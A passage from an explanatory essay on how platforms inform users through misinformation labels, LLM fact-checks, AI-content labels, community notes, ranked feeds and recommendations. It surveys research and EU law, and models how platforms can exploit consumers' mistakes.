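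Platforms can also remind users that misinformation exists without judging any particular post. *Curtailing False News, Amplifying Truth* reports an experiment on Twitter during the 2022 US midterm elections that compared such reminders with fact-checks, an extra confirmation click and prompts to consider the content. The reminders worked best, reducing the sharing of false news while increasing the sharing of true news. Because they label no individual posts, users also cannot misread the absence of a label.

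### Fact-checks written by a language model

Human fact-checkers can examine only a small share of what people post, so platforms have a reason to automate the work. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) tested fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5 on 2,159 Americans. Everyone saw the same 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw ChatGPT's assessment under each headline, some could click to reveal it, some saw fact-checks by people, and a control group saw no fact-checks.

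The researchers measured *discernment*, the share of true headlines that participants believed minus the share of false ones. Human fact-checks raised it by 18 percentage points. ChatGPT's fact-checks lowered it by 4.5 points when participants had to see them, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

This wasn't because ChatGPT's assessments were useless.

| ChatGPT's verdict | True headlines | False headlines | Share that were false |
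|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 | 13% |
| False | 4 | 18 | 82% |

A participant who knew this table could have judged 34 of the 40 headlines correctly by rejecting every one that ChatGPT called false and believing the rest. The verdict "unsure" was a strong sign that a headline was true, although the word itself doesn't suggest that.

DeVerna and colleagues found that belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false dropped by 12.75 points, and belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.12 points. They count both changes as harms, and for those headlines they were. But even a user who knew ChatGPT's error rates would make these mistakes, because 82% of the headlines it called false were false and 87% of those it was unsure about were true. That user would gain far more on the other headlines. The participants weren't told the error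 rates and got no feedback, so relying on ChatGPT misled them on some headlines without giving them most of the benefit on the others.

Participants who chose to see the fact-checks were more likely to believe false headlines, including those that ChatGPT had correctly identified as false. This doesn't show that the fact-checks caused the belief, because participants chose when to see them.

DeVerna told PsyPost that the version of ChatGPT in the study is now outdated. In later work with Kai-Cheng Yang, DeVerna found that chatbots still struggled at fact-checking but did better with a curated database of evidence, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. More accurate verdicts would help, but users would still have to guess what "unsure" meant, so a calibrated probability would be easier to use.

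### Labels for AI-generated content

Users tend to treat an "AI-generated" label as a warning, although it describes where a post came from, which may or may not be related to whether the post is true.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated it. The sample was random and nationally representative, unlike those in most earlier studies. The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.16 on a five-point scale, or 4.1% of its range. It also reduced interest in the policy but had no significant effect on support for the policy or on general concern about misinformation.

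A label about a false post's origin can reduce belief in its claims more than half as much as a label about its truth. In an experiment with AI-generated images, *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that the label "AI-Generated" lowered belief in the claims by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 for "False" and 0.27 for "Manipulated". But *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels On Perceived Accuracy, Message Credibility* reports a randomized trial in which labels on AI-generated misinformation had no significant effect on belief or sharing.

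Experiments that use only false posts can't show whether labels help people tell true from false. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, therefore showed 1,354 people in the EU and the US 24 posts, six for each combination of claim (true or false) and image (human-made or AI-generated). One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels on all the AI-generated images, and the third group saw labelling that was wrong for a third of the posts.

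Half of the claims were false whether the image was AI-generated or human-made, so the labels, though correct, gave no information about truth in this set of posts. Participants still used them to judge the claims. They correctly judged false claims with AI-generated images 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without. But participants who saw labels were also less likely to believe true claims with AI-generated images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made ones. This increased belief in unlabeled false claims is an implied truth effect, even though the labels only described how the images were made.

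Overall, labels made participants slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. The standard measure of this ability fell from 0.47 to 0.41, equivalent to a drop from about 59% to 58% correct for someone with no bias towards either answer. The decline was only just statistically significant. Participants would have avoided it by ignoring the labels, yet 76% of those who had seen them wanted them on real platforms.

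Outside the experiment, people might have good reason to be wary of AI-generated images if the claims that come with them are more often false. But whether a label should make them wary also depends on which images get labelled. Höltervennhoff and colleagues say that most platforms rely mainly on users to declare AI-generated content, and that taking a screenshot removes the metadata some platforms use to detect it. Suppose 100 posts have AI-generated images and half make false claims. If honest users label 40 of the 50 true posts and deceptive users label 10 of the 50 false ones, 20% of the labelled posts are false, compared with 80% of the unlabelled ones. A user who took the label as a sign of falsehood would then distrust the posts that are more likely to be true.

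How users interpret a label also depends on what they believe about the content around it. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues attributed identical, human-written Airbnb profiles to either a person or an AI. The AI attribution lowered trust only when participants thought the set contained both human-written and AI-written profiles.

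### When nobody has added a note

Some platforms let users write the corrections. On X, contributors propose *community notes*, other contributors rate them, and X shows a note if the ratings meet its criteria. Weibo, a Chinese social network with a similar system, reviews the notes itself.

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation*, collected 42,853 notes that Weibo users had written since 2023. Only 7.9% were visible on the original post when the researchers looked. Another 54.5% were not displayed even though the post was still up, and 34.7% were written for posts that were no longer accessible. The most active tenth of contributors wrote 76.2% of the notes.

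So a post may lack a note because it is accurate, because nobody wrote one, or because someone did and the platform never showed it. Even if 30% of posts were false and users wrote a correct note for each of them, displaying 7.9% of those notes would still leave a 28.3% chance that a post without a visible note is false. On X, the need for agreement among contributors may also make notes less likely to appear on polarizing posts, according to research that Lin and colleagues cite. If so, users can infer even less from a missing note on those posts.

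In May 2025, Weibo began to pay 5 to 50 yuan for approved notes. The number of contributors and notes rose sharply, while the quality of the notes followed its expected trend. It is unclear whether Weibo displayed more notes, and each note attracted fewer likes, comments and reposts than expected. Since 2025, X has let AI programs draft notes, which people still rate. Like payment, this increases the supply of notes, but it may not increase the number displayed. More drafts will let users infer more from a missing note only if the platform also shows more notes.

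### Users, platforms and the public

A label can benefit the user who sees it and harm everyone else. The user in the first table who loses 2.5 by sharing a false post shares nothing without labels. With them, this user shares the 94 posts out of every 100 that are unlabelled, of which 24 are false. The user gains 0.10 per post from the labels, but other people are shown the false ones.

A label can also help the public without helping the user who sees it. In the second experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, the "FALSE" stamp halved people's willingness to share false headlines that suited their politics, from 33.7% to 16.7%. The public benefits, but someone who shares such headlines to show which side they are on, and doesn't mind whether they are true, gains nothing from the stamp. They may be worse off if their friends can see it, because sharing the headline now makes them look foolish.

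The platform has its own interests, which Candogan and Drakopoulos model in *Optimal Signaling of Content Accuracy* (2020). Each post has a level of inaccuracy that the platform can see and users can't. A user who engages with a post gets a fixed benefit, plus a gain for each friend who also engages, minus a loss that grows with the post's inaccuracy. The platform sends each user a recommendation to engage or not.

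They prove that the platform needs only to set an inaccuracy threshold for each user, recommending posts below it and advising against the rest. Under any other policy, the platform could replace some recommended posts with more accurate ones it had advised against. Engagement would stay the same, misinformation would fall, and users would have more reason to follow the advice.

In a simple case with no friends, inaccuracy is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and engaging is worth 1 minus four times the inaccuracy. Without recommendations, engaging is worth −1 on average, so the user ignores everything.

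| Threshold | Posts the user engages with | Average inaccuracy of those posts | User's payoff per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | – | 0 |
| 0.125 | 12.5% | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 25% | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |

A platform that wants as much engagement as possible sets the threshold at 0.5, the highest at which the user will still follow its recommendations. A platform that only wants to minimize misinformation sets it at 0. The user would choose 0.25 and gets no benefit at either extreme. Increasing pressure on a platform to fight misinformation could therefore make users better off at first and then worse off, as the platform starts to warn them away from posts they would have been right to read.

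Friends make it easier for the platform to promote inaccurate posts. If two users each gain an extra 0.5 when the other engages with the same post, the platform can raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 and both will still follow it. When some users are better connected than others, the thresholds that maximize engagement depend on each person's position in the network. One person might then get a warning about a post that the platform recommends to another, so the absence of a warning would mean different things to them. A single threshold for everyone is enough to minimize misinformation.

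Hossain and colleagues point out that Candogan and Drakopoulos assume the platform knows exactly how inaccurate each post is. *Transparent Tagging for Strategic Social Nudges on User-Generated Misinformation* (2024) allows for detection errors. In this model, tags influence users' comments, and the prospect of critical comments encourages content providers to post more authentic material. The platform's best policy is to tag transparently even though its detector makes mistakes. Transparent tagging can therefore suit a platform that wants to improve what people post, but not necessarily one that wants engagement.

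### What the law requires

EU law mostly deals with labels about origin. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark output in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect that it is artificial. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. They must also disclose AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these duties. They fall on the companies that make or use the AI systems, so a platform that only hosts a post isn't their main target.

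The Digital Services Act covers platforms. It requires the largest ones to assess and reduce systemic risks, and lists prominent markings on deepfakes as one way to do so. Neither law requires a platform to label posts simply because they are false. China has gone further on AI-generated content, with labelling rules for both AI providers and the platforms that share it. According to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, the Trump administration has revoked most of the Biden administration's measures in this area.

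As of December 2026, no EU rule requires a platform to publish the full error rates of its labelling classifier. The Digital Services Act comes closest, by requiring platforms' transparency reports to include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated content moderation, which the largest platforms must break down by language. However, the Act defines moderation as action against content that is illegal or breaks the platform's terms, so labelling a post that is legal and within the terms may not count. Users also can't interpret a missing label from an overall error rate, because they need to know what share of false posts the platform fails to label. To estimate that share, someone would have to check a random sample of the posts that the platform did not label.

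## Recommendations and ranked feeds

Users can ignore a worthless label, but with a ranked feed the platform also decides what they see first and how far they must scroll to reach the rest. The no-loss result applies to a recommendation as long as every option stays as easy to reach as it was without one. If the platform hides some options or makes them harder to find, users who ignore the recommendation are no longer guaranteed to do as well as they would have without it.

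### Three lamps and a cost of looking

Suppose an online shop sells three desk lamps, X, Y and Z. One is right for the user and worth 10 to them, and the other two are worth 6 each. The user thinks X is the right lamp with probability 0.2, and Y and Z with probability 0.4 each, and can find out whether a lamp is right only by opening its page. The user loses nothing by opening the first page, but each further page takes time worth 1 to a patient user and 4 to a busy one. The shop can predict which lamp is right, but it makes the most money on X.

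On an open list, users can start anywhere, and they start with Y or Z. The patient user keeps opening pages until they find the right lamp, while the busy user buys the first lamp they look at.

| Arrangement | Patient user | Busy user | Busy users who buy X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open list, no advice | 9.2 | 7.6 | 0% |
| Open list, advice designed to sell X | 9.4 | 8.4 | 60% |
| Feed with X always first | 8.8 | 6.8 | 100% |
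| Feed with X always first and Z removed | 7.6 | 6.8 | 100% |
| Feed with the right lamp first | 10 | 10 | 20% |

In the second row, the shop recommends X whenever X is right and half the time when it isn't. Otherwise it recommends the right lamp. After a recommendation of X, all three lamps are equally likely to be right, which just satisfies the obedience constraint. Both users do better than the baseline even though the shop only wants to sell X.

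In the third row, the user knows that X always comes first, so they learn nothing from its position. Knowing this doesn't help, because they can't reach Y without going past X. The busy user loses 0.8 compared with the open list, and the patient user loses 0.4 in extra time.

A ranking can also help users a lot, as the last row shows, and a platform can sacrifice some of that benefit for its own gain. Suppose the shop put X first on 80% of visits, including every visit where X was right, and put the right lamp first on the rest. The busy user would still get 7.6, while the patient user would lose slightly, getting 9.1.

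What comes later in a feed matters too. Li, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Platform Recommendation and Competition in Search Markets*, model a user who accepts the first product worth at least u to them, where u satisfies

expected gain above u from the next inspection = cost of that inspection

The expected gain depends on how often the platform's ranking shows each type of product. If it shows good alternatives less often, u falls and users accept worse products, even though the product in front of them hasn't changed. Sellers may then change their prices, which a later section covers.

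### Users who know how the ranking works

Knowing the platform's policy does much to protect a user who receives a pure signal. In *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation*, Boleslavsky, Jungbauer and Shadmehr (2026) ask whether it also protects a user who sees a ranking. In their model, the platform sells a familiar product and a new one, knows which suits the user better, and earns more from the new one.

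To illustrate their model, suppose the familiar product is worth 0.5, and the new one is worth 1 if it suits the user and 0 if it doesn't. The platform earns a commission only on the new product. A fifth of users are "captives", who buy whichever product comes first. The rest are "searchers", who can also look at the second product, which lowers their payoff by 0.2. Half the time, the new product's page reveals whether it suits the user.

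| Chance that the new product suits | Arrangement | Captives | Searchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Users choose where to start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20% | Secret ranking | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| 20% | Known ranking | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| 10% | Users choose where to start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10% | Secret ranking | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| 10% | Known ranking | 0.08 | 0.33 |

When the ranking rule is secret, the platform does best by always putting the new product first. When users know the rule and the new product has a 20% chance of suiting them, the platform puts the familiar product first on a third of visits, and only when the new product would not suit the user. A new product that is ranked first then has a 30% chance of suiting the user, which is just enough to stop searchers from looking further. Both groups gain because the platform sometimes leads them straight to the better product.

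At 10%, the platform puts the new product first only when that product is wrong for the user. Searchers who see the familiar product first then infer that the new one is probably better and look for it. Captives can't search, so they end up with the wrong product even more often than under the secret ranking. Boleslavsky and colleagues find that, in general, searchers can gain or lose from transparency in this situation, depending on how much effort searching takes and how much it reveals.

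The platform might also send a separate recommendation under a policy that users know. It would then use the recommendation to persuade searchers and put the new product first on every visit, giving both groups the same payoffs as under the secret ranking. Further transparency can therefore undo the benefit of partial transparency. In all of these cases, users do worse than if they could choose where to start.

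### Trying things for the benefit of later users

In the cases above, the platform knows which option is best. When an option is new, often nobody knows how good it is until somebody tries it, and each user would rather let others try it.

Suppose a platform offers two podcasts, A and B, and each podcast's value is the same for every user. A is worth 6 or 2 with equal probability, so 4 on average. B is worth 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing, so 3 on average. Users arrive one at a time, and only the platform can see what earlier users thought. Without advice, everyone would pick A and get 4 on average.

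The first user picks A, and the platform learns its value. If A is worth 2, the second user would gain 1 on average by trying B. If A is worth 6, they would lose 3 on average, but might discover something that later users would much prefer. The platform recommends B whenever A is worth 2, and with probability x when A is worth 6. The second user will follow the recommendation if

0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × x × 3 ≥ 0

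which means that x can be at most 1/3. The third user has more reason to trust a recommendation of B, because by then the platform may know that B is worth 10. This lets the platform send the third user to B whenever nobody has tried it yet. From the fourth user on, the platform knows both values.

| User | Platform recommends whatever looks best | Platform explores |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 4 |
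| Second | 4.5 | 4 |
| Third | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Fourth and later | 5.2 | 5.8 |

Exploring leaves the second and third users worse off by 0.5 and 0.8, respectively, and everyone after them better off by 0.6. The obedience constraint guarantees only that nobody falls below the no-signal baseline of 4. Full disclosure would produce the middle column, because a user who could see all the earlier ratings would never try B once A had turned out to be worth 6. Later users benefit here because the platform told earlier users less than it knew.

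Kremer, Mansour and Perry worked out the best policy for this kind of problem in *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"* (2014). Che and Hörner (2018) study a new product that users try over time. In their model, the platform recommends the product to some users before it has any evidence that the product is good. It makes these recommendations at a low rate at first, because users know that an early recommendation is unlikely to be based on evidence.

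The guarantee holds only on average across the situations in which a user might get a recommendation. When the platform sends the third user to B, it may already know that A is worth 6 and expect only 3 from B. *Fiduciary Bandits* (Bahar and colleagues, 2020) imposes a stricter rule on *bandit algorithms*, which learn by choosing options and observing the results. Given all the platform's information at the time, each recommendation must be worth at least as much on average as what the user would get alone. In the podcast example, this rules out trying B once A is known to be worth 6. But if the platform had found a third podcast worth 8, it could send 60% of users to that one and 40% to B, for an average of exactly 6.

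A platform that controls the order of a feed can get users to explore without having to persuade them. *Dual Learning* (Janssen and Mauring, 2025) models a monopoly platform that first experiments with its rankings and later ranks only the products that early users bought. The early users provide the information through their own searching, and no obedience constraint limits how much searching the platform can ask of them.

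Platforms can also explore users' tastes by accident. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment in which a short-video platform tried to get users to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it raised the ranking of videos in which celebrities reminded viewers to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and engagement stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm, which learned from the reminders that some users liked celebrity videos more than it had predicted. Those users' feeds may have matched their tastes better afterward, but the experiment measured use and not welfare, so it can't show whether the extra use made them better off.

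### When the platform misjudges people's tastes

A platform that tries only to please its users can still harm some of them. *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025) models a recommender that measures users' tastes with some error. Each user belongs to a majority or a minority, and gets a payoff of 1 from content that suits their group and 0 from other content. The model has the same mathematics as the story of the prosecutor and the judge, with the algorithm as the judge and the measurement error as the investigation.

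Suppose 30% of users are in the minority, and the error follows a bell curve with the same spread for both groups. The table gives the results when the spread is zero, half the distance between the two groups' true tastes, and equal to that distance.

| Spread of the error | Users shown minority content | Minority users well matched | Majority users well matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 100% | 100% |
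| 0.5 | 27% | 72% | 92% |
| 1 | 17% | 36% | 91% |

As the measurements get worse, the algorithm relies more on the prior, which favours the majority. Minority content gets less than its share, and the gap between the groups widens.

With no measurements, the algorithm would show everyone majority content and match 70% of users correctly. Even with the largest error in the table, it matches about 75%, so users gain on average. But the share of majority users matched correctly falls from 100% to 91%. The no-loss result applies to whoever makes the choice, and here the algorithm chooses for the average user. Majority users know what they like, but that doesn't help if the platform has already filled their feed. If users could easily choose either kind of content themselves, everyone could have a perfect match.

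Errors that differ between the groups can reverse the pattern. If the platform recognizes every minority user but also misclassifies an equal number of majority users as minority users, it can show minority content to 60% of users, twice the minority's share. All minority users are then well matched, compared with 57% of majority users.

Minority content can exceed the minority's share of users under some symmetric errors, although Haupt states that it can't under any. Suppose 30% of users are in the minority and a classifier is right about 80% of each group. It correctly flags 24% of all users as minority and wrongly flags another 14%. Most flagged users are in the minority, so the algorithm shows minority content to everyone it flags, which is 38% of users. Haupt's claim does hold for the bell-shaped errors in the table. Under any symmetric error, minority users are matched no better than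 majority users, and in the classifier example the two groups are matched equally well.

### What field experiments have found

In the models, a ranking partly informs users and partly changes which options are easy to reach. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, tried to separate these two effects on MovieLens, a noncommercial site that recommends films but doesn't show them. For each of over 1,000 users, they randomly divided the 750 films the site would most strongly recommend into three groups. The site could recommend films in the first group, only asked the user about films in the second, which drew attention to them without recommending them, and did neither for the third.

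Over six months, users watched 1.2% of the films in the third group. Asking users about a film raised this share by 0.2 percentage points, and making the film eligible for recommendation raised it by 1.8 points. Recommendations also increased visits to a film's details page by 4.5 points, from 1.2%, but asking about the film did not. When users were unsure about a film, a recommendation made them more certain and moved their expectations towards the site's prediction. A later version of the study, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2026), concludes that information matters more than attention, particularly for less experienced users.

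That fits the theory of signals well, but MovieLens earns no commission. A survey question about a film is also much weaker exposure than seeing it at the top of a feed every evening. In 2025 conference slides on hotel rankings, Kaye finds that both search costs and users' beliefs explain why people favour the top options.

The best evidence on welfare comes from online shopping. *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (Korganbekova and Zuber, 2024) reports an experiment on 9 million people at Wayfair, a furniture retailer where Zuber works, from January 2020 to December 2021. Some people saw products ranked according to their browsing history, and others saw bestsellers first. Those with personalized rankings were 10% less likely to return what they bought and 2.3% more likely to buy again in the same category. Both results suggest better matches between shoppers and products, and measuring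 them doesn't require a model of what shoppers want.

Estimating the value of those matches requires a model. Korganbekova and Zuber simulated what would happen if browsers deleted people's history after seven days without a visit, leaving the retailer with less information about them. Consumer welfare fell from about $25 to $20 in the simulation. Price-sensitive people who found searching a burden lost the most, and some of them left the site sooner or bought something less suitable.

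Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov (2024), in *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, used a large randomized experiment to work out what a retailer's algorithm was optimizing, and found that it gave some weight to profit. Personalized rankings still raised consumer surplus substantially compared with bestseller rankings, and led people to search and buy more. Aridor and colleagues identify this retailer as Wayfair too, so the two studies are evidence about one company.

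Some evidence suggests that ranking for profit need not harm users much. Greminger (2022) finds that rankings designed to maximize revenue can raise consumer welfare nearly as much as rankings designed for consumers. Kaye also estimates that personalization helps consumers when hotels keep their prices fixed, though price changes can reverse this, as a later section explains.

All of these comparisons are between one ranking and another. With thousands of products, there is no equivalent of the open list of three lamps, and some ranking is probably better for nearly everyone than none. *Artificial intelligence recommendations* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2024) supports this with simulations that compare shoppers who searched at random to shoppers who first saw one recommended product and could then search for something better. The recommendation raised expected utility by up to 6%.

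Recommendations may also lead users to search less on their own. In a field experiment with an online retailer, *How Do Recommendations Help Consumers Search Products?* (2023) found that shoppers given recommendations made less use of the site's other search tools. This saves effort if the recommendations are good, but it leaves shoppers with less information of their own to protect them if the platform later starts to favour its own interests.

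### Platforms that favour their own products

*Self-preferencing* is a platform's practice of ranking its own products above those of competitors. Calvano and colleagues review two studies of Amazon by Farronato and colleagues. In the first, volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded what they saw and bought. They seldom looked past the first few results. In the second, the researchers replaced some search results with products from further down the list, which sold at least as well as the ones they replaced.

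This shows that Amazon could shift sales towards its own brands by ranking them higher. It's less clear whether shoppers would be worse off, because the promoted products may have been just as good. Sales alone can't settle this, because busy users, like those in the lamp example, buy whatever comes first, whether it's the right lamp or the one the shop most wants to sell. Returns and repeat purchases, as in the Wayfair experiment, would be better evidence.

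The EU's Digital Markets Act prohibits the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, from ranking their own products more favourably than similar products from other firms. A platform may still be free to favour whichever outside seller pays the highest commission, which might affect users in the same way.

### What the EU requires platforms to disclose

The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems and why some parameters matter more than others. The largest platforms must also offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, meaning the automated analysis of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests.

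The disclosures tell users much less about the signalling policy than they are assumed to know. Li and colleagues note that Amazon names price, delivery speed and satisfaction after purchase among the signals it uses in product search. A shopper who reads this still can't work out the probability that the first result is the best one for them. To do that, they would need to know how often each kind of product comes first when it is the best match and when it isn't. A platform could bring users closer to this knowledge by publishing outcomes, such as how often people keep the top result after buying it. But a ranking can make users worse off even when they fully understand how it works, as the lamp example shows.

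A feed without profiling could protect users better. If users can easily switch and can tell which feed serves them better, the personalized feed can't leave them worse off than the alternative. But the platform also designs the alternative, and the feed that always puts lamp X first would meet the requirement because it uses no personal data. Boleslavsky and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about a social norm against personalized rankings. In their model, the norm leads to the platform's preferred outcome, in which everyone sees the more profitable product first.

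An outright ban on personalization might be worse still. In further simulations, Calvano and colleagues required the platform to recommend the same products to everybody. Prices fell, but consumers were worse off overall because the recommended products suited them less well. The Act doesn't go that far, since users can keep the personalized feed.

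## Predicting users' weaknesses instead of the quality of options

A platform can increase its sales by predicting which product is best for a user, or by predicting which product the user will overrate. It can make both predictions accurately from the same records of clicks and purchases. The no-loss result assumes that users' choices serve their own welfare, but a platform that predicts users' errors can profit from choices that don't.

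### Products that look better than they are

Some products are appealing at first because of attractive packaging, clever advertising or delayed costs, but the appeal wears off. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) calls this quality "glossiness". The team's earlier working paper, *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (2023), gives the full model.

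Every product in the model is either good or bad. Only bad products disappoint, and all of them eventually do, so a user who is disappointed once learns that the product is bad. But some bad products are glossy, and the gloss hides their faults until it fades. The platform offers one product at a time and charges exactly what the user expects it to be worth.

The user knows how common gloss is and how quickly it tends to fade. As time passes without a disappointment, the user becomes more confident in the product but still allows for the chance that gloss is hiding a fault. If the platform knows no more than the user, the user's expectations are right on average and the user breaks even.

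Now suppose the platform has learned from similar customers which products will look glossy to this user. Since only bad products are glossy, it knows that these products are bad. The user still learns correctly from their own experience but doesn't realize what the platform knows, so they infer nothing from which product it offers or at what price.

In a simplified version, half of the products in a large catalogue are good and worth 1 a month to the user. The other half are bad and worth nothing, with a quarter of the catalogue bad but glossy and a quarter bad without gloss. The platform picks one product for the user to try for up to a year, and the user leaves after a disappointment. A bad product without gloss disappoints in the first month, and a glossy one disappoints in the month after its gloss fades.

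The user pays 0.5 in the first month. If nothing goes wrong, the product is either good or glossy, so the user thinks it is good with probability 2/3 and pays 2/3 each month. Once any gloss would have faded, the user is certain the product is good and pays 1.

| Months before gloss fades | Platform's income from a glossy product | Platform's income from a product without gloss | Platform offers | User's net gain |
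|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 | 7.61 | No gloss | 0.39 |
| 8 | 5.83 | 6.06 | No gloss | 1.94 |
| 9 | 6.50 | 5.83 | Glossy | −6.50 |
| 11 | 7.83 | 5.39 | Glossy | −7.83 |

When gloss fades fast, a customer who buys a glossy product soon leaves, so the platform avoids selling one. The user benefits because the price still includes a discount for the risk of gloss, even though the platform has removed that risk. The longer gloss can last, the longer the user gets this discount. But if gloss lasts nine months, the platform does better by selling the glossy product, and the user spends most of the year paying for something worthless.

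Acemoglu and colleagues prove the same pattern in their full model, where the platform can offer another product after a disappointment. Predicting gloss always raises the platform's profits. It makes users better off if gloss fades quickly enough and worse off if it lasts long enough. The results still hold when the predictions contain some error.

More products make lasting gloss more harmful, because the platform is more likely to have a glossy one to offer. In the example with gloss that lasts 11 months, the user breaks even if the platform has only one randomly chosen product, since it can't choose which to offer. The user's average loss is 1.96 with two products, 5.35 with five and 7.25 with ten. If gloss lasted only one month, more products would help the user, because the platform would be more likely to have one without gloss. The theorem about larger catalogues applies when gloss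 lasts, users initially think the products are about equally promising, and there are already enough products.

These results depend on users not drawing conclusions from which product the platform offers. In one equilibrium with fully rational users, they treat any offer other than the most promising product as a sign of manipulation, so the platform can't use its predictions. These users avoid the harm but also miss the benefit they could have had when gloss is short-lived. Acemoglu and colleagues leave open whether real users would learn to be suspicious and whether competition between platforms would help.

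### Predicting value and predicting mistakes

Heidhues, Köster and Kőszegi (2023), in *Steering Fallible Consumers*, separate the two kinds of prediction more directly. A platform offers a user one product at a fixed price. The user's impression of it is

w = v + m

where v is the product's true value to the user, after the price, and m is the user's mistake. The platform earns a commission on each sale, so it offers whatever the user is most likely to buy. It may base this choice on predictions of v, of m, or of the value the user perceives. As in the glossiness model, the user doesn't allow for how the platform chose.

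Suppose 40% of products are worth 1 to the user and the other 60% are worth −1. The user judges half of all products correctly, overrates a quarter by 2 and underrates a quarter by 2, whatever their true value. They buy any product they think has a positive value. The last column adds a fee of 0.5 that the user doesn't notice.

| What the platform predicts | Offers the user buys | User's gain | User's gain with hidden fee |
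|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45% | 0.15 | −0.08 |
| Which products are good for the user | 75% | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Which products the user overrates | 100% | −0.20 | −0.70 |
| Which products the user would buy | 100% | 0.33 | −0.17 |

A platform that cares only about sales would predict users' mistakes rather than products' value, because it sells more that way. The user then buys every product, including the 60% that are bad for them.

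In the last row, the platform offers products that the user would have bought if they had come across them. Whether this helps the user depends on whether their purchases tend to be good, which Heidhues and colleagues call *buying reasonably*. Without the hidden fee they do, so buying more often helps the user, but with the fee the average purchase is a bad one, and buying more often does more harm.

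A rational user could benefit even from a platform that predicts mistakes. If they knew the platform had picked a product they would overrate by 2, they could subtract 2 from their impression to find its true value. In the example without the fee, they would gain 0.40, compared with 0.15 from random offers. Heidhues and colleagues prove a general version of this result for platforms with many products and accurate predictions.

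Exploiting mistakes can also help people who buy too little. If 90% of the products in the example were good, steering the user towards those they overrate would raise their gain from 0.65 to 0.80, because it would stop them from rejecting good ones. Heidhues and colleagues suggest that life insurance may be a real case. Many working-age people have too little of it, and brokers steer customers towards policies that look more attractive without being worth more.

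Heidhues and colleagues argue that harmful cases are probably more common. Sellers have good reason to hide fees, and platforms routinely test different ways of marketing the same product. Because the product stays the same, such a test mostly finds the presentation that makes people value it more highly. It could also find the clearest description, though, so the argument is only suggestive. They think steering is more likely to help when a platform uses only the interests people declare or the narrow category they are searching in.

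### Advertising that changes what people will pay

In those models, a product has a true value that the user misjudges. Dai and Koh (2024), in *Flexible Demand Manipulation*, instead study advertising that can raise each person's willingness to pay by a chosen amount, at a cost. They measure consumers' gains both by what people would have paid before the advertising and by what they will pay after it.

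In the paper's main example, people's initial valuations are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a single seller charges everyone the same price. Without advertising, the seller charges 0.50. If advertising has to raise everyone's valuation equally, the seller's best price is about 0.57. If the seller can target people individually, the price rises to about 0.82. The seller finds people who would pay a little less than 0.82 and raises their valuations just enough to make them buy.

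Suppose one of them would originally have paid up to 0.70. Paying 0.82 leaves them 0.12 worse off by that valuation, although they break even by their new one. Someone who would have paid up to 0.90 without any advertising also loses, because the price has risen from 0.50.

Targeted advertising could also lower the price to about 0.27. The seller earns 0.25 by charging 0.50 to half of the population, so it would accept the lower price only if about 93% of people bought. An advertiser acting for consumers could achieve this by raising all valuations between about 0.07 and 0.27 to 0.27, though it isn't obvious who would pay for such a campaign. Most people would pay less, but someone with an initial valuation of 0.10 would be persuaded to buy at a loss of 0.17. The harm therefore comes from the advertiser's aims as well as its ability to target people.

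### When people keep watching but gain less

A platform can exploit its users' weaknesses without trying to. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) studies a platform that wants to make its users happy but measures their happiness by how long they stay. The paper compares this platform to a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

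In their model, a user thinks carefully about whether to open an app but has less control once inside. Each item has probability p of triggering an impulse to go straight to the next one, a property that Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness". Otherwise, the user stops to consider whether to leave. After each item, there is a probability q that the user still has a considered interest in seeing more. While this interest lasts, each item is worth v on average, and afterwards it is worth nothing. Each item also takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. For a user who opens the app,

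expected gain = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the time when the user wants to be on the platform. The second covers the time they spend scrolling on impulse after they have lost interest.

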